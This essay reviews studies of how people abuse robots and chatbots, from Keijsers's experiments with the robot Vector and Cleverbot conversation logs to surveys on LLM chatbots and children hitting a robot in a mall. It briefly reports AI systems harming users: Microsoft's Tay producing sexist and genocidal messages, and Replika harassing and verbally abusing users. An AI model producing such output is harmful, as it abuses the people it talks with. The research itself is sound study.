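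Keijsers and colleagues built these pairs in three rounds of pilot testing. They wrote 12 reviews based on real ones, and raters scored each for how positive, informative and condescending it was. The researchers kept pairs that differed mainly in condescension, reworded them and tested them again. In the last round, 43 people rated four pairs, and only two of the pairs met the standard.

People who had read that Vector had a mind were not significantly less likely than the others to pick a condescending review (p = .262). Oddly, in an unplanned analysis, people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to pick one. The odds roughly tripled with each extra point on the condemnation scale (odds ratio 3.13, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 7.73), so a person with an even chance of picking a condescending review would have about a 76% chance if they scored one point higher.

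Keijsers and colleagues suggest that protecting something from harm may be separate from respecting it. People often treat pets this way. They would be horrified to see someone kick the dog, but they will happily dress it in a silly hat. The idea fits the video study, where viewers condemned the abuse of the robot but found it less acceptable for the robot to fight back than for the human. It also fits the teenagers who would protect a robot but also sell it.

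However, the reviews are weak evidence for it. In the second pair, the condescending review describes Vector as not the brightest, but adorable and cute to watch. Raters gave it an average of 3.15 on a scale where 5 meant "not condescending at all", so they found it slightly closer to harmless than to insulting. Someone who had grown fond of Vector might well choose it, and would also object to people shaking him. Someone indifferent to Vector might choose the lukewarm review about his limited range, which counted as respectful. Fondness alone could therefore produce the odds ratio, without any wish to humiliate. The paper doesn't report how many people chose each review, which would help to check this.

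Keijsers and colleagues acknowledge that the measure was subtle and that they don't know whether anyone picked a review to humiliate the robot, an intent their definition of bullying requires. The sample was also small, with about 33 people per group, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, such as 50% of one group against 82% of the other. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a description can change what people condemn, but it leaves open whether a description changes what they do.

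### What people believe and what robots are owed

Keijsers and colleagues connect their findings with the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who argue that a robot's moral status should depend primarily on how people perceive it rather than on what it is. As Keijsers and colleagues summarise this view, whether it is wrong to kick a robot depends on whether the person kicking it thinks it can feel pain or humiliation. They say their results support the view because people judged the same act towards the same robot differently depending on what they believed about the robot. Gunkel has also worked on the psychology, and in *I saw it on YouTube!* Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) say that robots could change the existing division between property and persons.

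The experiments are evidence of how people make moral judgements, but Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's claim about how people should make them needs a further argument, which questionnaires can't supply. In Keijsers's theory, people who dehumanize a human victim perceive less of a mind in that person, yet the victim deserves decent treatment just as much. If perception doesn't determine what people owe each other, someone has to explain why it would determine what they owe robots. One could answer that humans really do have minds and robots don't, but that would concede that what a thing is affects how people should treat it.

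Keijsers and colleagues conclude that making a robot seem to have a mind does not appear to discourage bullying, so designers will need other ways to protect robots in public. This is a sensible warning against relying on empathy, but the finding depends on the review choices, and a non-significant result from 67 people cannot show that seeming to have a mind has no effect.

A robot could also answer back. In HRI Podcast's *The Case For Rude Robots* (2025), Keijsers, a linguist and a computer scientist discussed the pros and cons of robots that can be rude to people. The video study gives one reason for caution, because viewers were less willing to excuse retaliation by a robot than by a man. However, the study showed blows, not rudeness.

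### Kindness to robots

Philosophers disagree about whether kindness to a robot is admirable for what it reveals about the person, even if cruelty is wrong for that reason. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, Robert Sparrow argues that "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness" but sees no reason to praise somebody for treating a robot kindly. Coeckelbergh replied that virtue and vice should be symmetrical.

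*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. Keijsers was not an author, but the study came from the same university. The researchers wrote 40 short stories about people's treatment of robots and sorted them into ten levels, from the least to the most morally permissible. Each of 146 American adults read four stories from one level, then rated the character of the person in each story and how permissible the act was. Participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

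They based this on the shape of the curve relating the two ratings, which is weak evidence because the three permissibility questions were hardly measuring one thing. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a questionnaire's items agree with each other, was .288, and researchers usually want at least .7.

The character ratings are more informative. Averaged across the stories, they were about 3.1 out of 10 for the worst treatment and 7.9 for the best, each 2.4 points from the midpoint. For the second-worst and second-best treatment they were 3.7 and 8.3, so praise was, if anything, stronger than blame. This counts against the pattern we would expect from Sparrow's intuition, although the researchers had sorted the stories using the same weak permissibility questions, so the best acts may not have been exactly as good as the worst were bad.

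Sparrow could accept all of this and reply that people praise things that don't deserve it. It is also unclear what the readers were praising. According to Scimex's *Being kind to a robot makes you a good person*, the stories showed no specific robot, so one reader may have pictured a humanoid and another a vacuum cleaner.

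## Abuse observed outside the laboratory: chatbot users and children in a shopping mall

The people who shook Vector in the laboratory were following instructions, and those who chose a review for it knew that a researcher would see their choice. Researchers who study abuse outside the laboratory avoid both problems, because they don't have to provoke anyone, which ethics boards object to, and the abusers have no experimenter to impress. But these researchers can't control who meets which machine, so it is much harder to tell what caused the abuse.

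Chatbots suit this kind of research because every conversation leaves a written record. In an early example reported by Times Higher Education, Antonella De Angeli analysed conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot by the British developer Rollo Carpenter. She found that 11% of the conversations were pornographic, although Carpenter had programmed Jabberwacky to avoid sexual terms. Some people talked to it with respect and even compassion, but De Angeli thought that others saw machines as threats that had to be "put in their place". *Verbal abuse in human-chatterbot conversations* develops this idea, suggesting that users insult a chatbot to mark the difference between themselves and the machine. If so, a more humanlike chatbot might attract more insults, because the difference is less obvious.

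### Insults and advances to Cleverbot

Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel looked for such a pattern in *What's to bullying a bot?* (2021). They collected 283 conversations between users and Cleverbot, a later chatbot by Carpenter. Users made verbally aggressive and sexual comments more often when Cleverbot's behaviour seemed more humanlike.

Coding such conversations is hard. One approach is to count words in ready-made categories such as swearing, using a program like Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which the paper cites. This is quick and consistent, but it would treat "you're damn clever" as hostile and miss "I'd unplug you if I could". Human readers can tell the difference but sometimes disagree, so researchers measure how well the readers agree with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

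Keijsers already had reason to distrust automatic tools. In 2019 she and two colleagues tested Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's services for detecting emotion in text on chatbot conversations. The services agreed moderately with each other but matched human ratings poorly. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser also thought a simple label too crude for the abuse they collected from users of three conversational systems, so they used finer categories in *ConvAbuse* (2021).

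The number of insults in a conversation is a count, which can't fall below zero and is often zero, so ordinary linear regression suits it badly. The usual alternative is Poisson regression, and the Cleverbot paper cites a guide to it. In its simplest form, with an adjustment for the length of the conversation, the model is:

log(expected insults) = a + b × humanlikeness + log(number of user messages)

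Because of the last term, the model estimates insults per message, so a long conversation doesn't count as more abusive just because it is long. Each extra point of humanlikeness multiplies the expected rate of insults by e^b. If b were 0.4, one more point would mean about 1.5 times as many insults per message.

Insults tend to cluster, because someone who has insulted a chatbot once is likely to do it again. A plain Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but clustering pushes the variance above the mean. The model then overstates the precision of its estimates, and a few abusive users can produce a significant result. In logs of one chatbot that competed for Amazon's Alexa Prize, slightly more than 10% of conversations contained something offensive. At that rate, only about 30 of the 283 Cleverbot conversations would have contained anything offensive.

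### Did humanlike replies cause the abuse?

Keijsers and her co-authors warn against inferring a cause, because they didn't manipulate how humanlike Cleverbot was. The way Cleverbot works makes a cause even harder to infer. It records what users type, searches that record for exchanges that resemble the current one, and replies with something a person once wrote at a similar point. Its replies are all sentences written by people, but they vary in how well they fit the conversation. Cleverbot will seem most human when a user types something that many others have typed and that people tend to answer in the same way.

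People who are called stupid often reply that the other person is stupid, so a record of past conversations will contain plenty of suitable comebacks. Sexual advances are about as predictable as insults, but someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap may get an unrelated reply. Abuse could therefore have made Cleverbot seem more humanlike, even if humanlike replies did not provoke abuse.

Cleverbot can also pass abuse from one user to another, because it reuses what earlier users typed. A user who swears may be answering an earlier user's insult. In that case the reply did provoke the abuse, but because it was rude, not because it was humanlike. An extreme case of a chatbot picking up abuse was Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Within 16 hours its messages had gone from cheerful to sexist and genocidal, which *Verbal Disinhibition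 towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* attributes to the abuse people had directed at it.

It is also possible that neither caused the other. A user who is having fun will probably write more, which gives Cleverbot more context for finding a fitting reply. They may also try more things on it, including insults and advances. Adjusting for the number of messages removes only part of this effect, because a playful user may also be ruder per message than a bored one.

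The order of the messages would help to separate these explanations. Insults should tend to follow a run of convincing replies if humanlike replies provoke abuse, and come before the convincing replies if abuse prompts them. The order would not settle the question, though, because conversations stay on a topic for several lines at a time. A better test would randomly assign users to two versions of Cleverbot, one that gives the best-fitting reply it can find and one designed to give a worse reply.

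Experiments with other chatbots have shown that a reply can change how much abuse follows. When researchers compared ways of responding to offensive users, the rate of repeat offences was 92% with the evasive replies that commercial assistants gave and 43% with the best alternative. So it is plausible that Cleverbot's replies affected its users, but those researchers varied the strategy of the reply, not how human it seemed.

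### Chatbots that make mistakes

In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) varied how humanlike a chatbot was. In their first online experiment, 175 people used either a humanlike or a less humanlike version, both of which worked without errors. The humanlike version produced no more frustration or aggression than the less humanlike one.

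This is weak evidence against the simplest reading of the Cleverbot result, that humanlikeness alone provokes abuse, because the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Brendel and his co-authors estimate that about 10% of users are aggressive to chatbots. If the two groups were equal in size and 10% of one was aggressive, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if at least about 26% of the other was aggressive.

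In the second experiment, with 201 people, both versions made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors drove aggression, especially among impulsive people. People who perceived the chatbot as more human were more frustrated by its errors, perhaps because they expected more of it, but they were also more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration. When they became frustrated, they were less likely to use highly offensive words.

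The last of these results is compatible with the Cleverbot study, because a chatbot can receive more insults even if each one is milder. The first suggests another way humanlikeness could lead to abuse. Cleverbot often loses track of the conversation, and an irrelevant reply is more annoying when the earlier replies made sense. However, these pathways depend on how human each participant thought the chatbot was, which the researchers could influence but not assign. For example, an easygoing person might both find a chatbot more human and swear at it less.

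In a statement from TU Dresden (2024), Brendel advised software developers to be cautious with humanlike features such as a name, age or gender. That is reasonable for a customer service chatbot, whose users want something done and get angry when it fails. Someone who opens Cleverbot to pass the time has less reason to be frustrated by a wrong answer and may even hope for a silly one.

Park, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of offensive language in human-artificial intelligence chatbot interaction*, surveyed 645 people and found that those who perceived chatbots as more humanlike were more likely to use offensive words with them. The words were about acquaintances they disliked, ethnic groups and political parties, so the survey measured something different from the Cleverbot study of the same year, though it seems to support it. These users were talking to a chatbot much as they might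 complain to a friend, and the finding shows only that people say more of what they would say to a person when they see the chatbot as more humanlike. A plain count of offensive words would also be a poor measure of abuse, because a user who curses their boss would get the same score as one who curses Cleverbot.

### Chatbots built on large language models

Cleverbot's replies ranged from convincing to nonsensical. Chatbots built on large language models, which compose new text instead of retrieving old lines, are fluent nearly all the time. How humanlike they seem is more likely to depend on their apparent character, such as their warmth or competence.

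Xi, Yu and Ji (2024) surveyed 1,000 users of such chatbots in China for *Enhancing or impeding?*. People who saw a chatbot as competent and rational reported less aggression towards it, while people who saw it as empathetic and moral reported more. The researchers explain this by identity threat, a feeling that the chatbot undermines what makes humans distinctive. This feeling was stronger when people saw the chatbot as empathetic and weaker when they saw it as competent. It was more strongly linked to aggression among people who valued the chatbot emotionally, and less strongly among those who valued it economically.

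In the Chinese survey, competence was associated with less threat and empathy with more. This fits poorly with the suggestion that people in the punishment experiment found a robot more threatening if it seemed intelligent, but the two kinds of threat are different. Someone may accept that a chatbot is better at arithmetic and still resent one that offers comfort, without worrying that either will take over the world.

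The survey can't show that perceiving a chatbot as empathetic causes aggression. Xi and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which fits a proposed chain of causes to people's answers. A good fit doesn't prove that the chain runs in the proposed direction, and here all the answers came from one survey. People who insult a chatbot may get patient, soothing replies and then rate it as more empathetic. This would be the same problem as with Cleverbot, except that the replies would be polite rather than comebacks. People may also forget how they treated a chatbot, or not want to admit it.

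Work on AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, doesn't settle the matter either. *Exploring the Dark Tetrad in Human–GenAI Relationships* (2025) deals with abuse of these companions, but its publisher, Sage, has issued an expression of concern about the ethical approval reported in the article. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025) analyses 35,390 excerpts from conversations between 10,149 users and the companion Replika, but it looks at harm by the chatbot, including harassment and verbal abuse. Any study of abuse by users would have to account for the chatbot's behaviour, because some users may be retaliating.

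It is still unclear whether the Cleverbot pattern holds for newer chatbots. The Chinese survey supports it for empathy but contradicts it for competence. Conversation logs from a chatbot trained to stay polite could provide a stronger test than Cleverbot's did, because such a chatbot doesn't reuse human comebacks. If users still insulted it more when it seemed more human, the pattern would be harder to explain as the result of insults prompting humanlike replies.

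### Children and a robot in a shopping mall

The Cleverbot result doesn't contradict the 2018 finding that people who attributed less mind to a robot abused it more. A chatbot can give humanlike replies without users attributing a mind to it, and a transcript doesn't show whether users thought Cleverbot could feel anything. Both findings could be true if, as Keijsers proposed, a machine has to be "close enough to be bullied".

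Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues placed a humanoid robot called Robovie in the hallway of a Japanese shopping mall, where some children insulted it, repeatedly blocked its way, and kicked and punched it. Over 13 days, the researchers interviewed children whose abuse had been serious and had included physical contact, and asked what they thought of the robot. They obtained 23 usable interviews, with children aged five to nine. Most said they had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it.

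According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, 74% of the children (17) called the robot humanlike and 13% (3) called it machinelike. Half believed that what they did was stressful or painful for it, so believing that a robot can suffer doesn't always stop a child from hitting it.

The interviews don't show whether seeing the robot as humanlike makes children less likely to abuse it, because the researchers interviewed only abusers. If 90% of all the children who met the robot would have called it humanlike, the 74% among abusers would mean that children who saw it that way were less likely to abuse it. If the figure for all children were 50%, it would mean that they were more likely to. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 74% runs from about 54% to 87%.

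The abuse may also have influenced the children's answers. Children who have kicked a robot and watched it react have new evidence about whether it can feel, and six-year-olds who know an adult just saw them do it may say whatever they think will end the conversation. But if the answers are accurate, they fit Keijsers's point about lampposts, since a child who wants to see a reaction has little reason to hit something that can't react. Children who were only curious would not count as bullies by her definition.

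The researchers relied on adults, rather than the children's sympathy, to stop the abuse in the mall. They programmed the robot to estimate when it was at risk and head for a more crowded area or a taller person, so that an adult could step in. In another experiment, researchers had a robot show anger when children obstructed it. They designed furious, quiet and scolding versions. People who watched videos of them recognised all three as anger, but only the furious version made children obstruct the robot less often, possibly because it frightened them.
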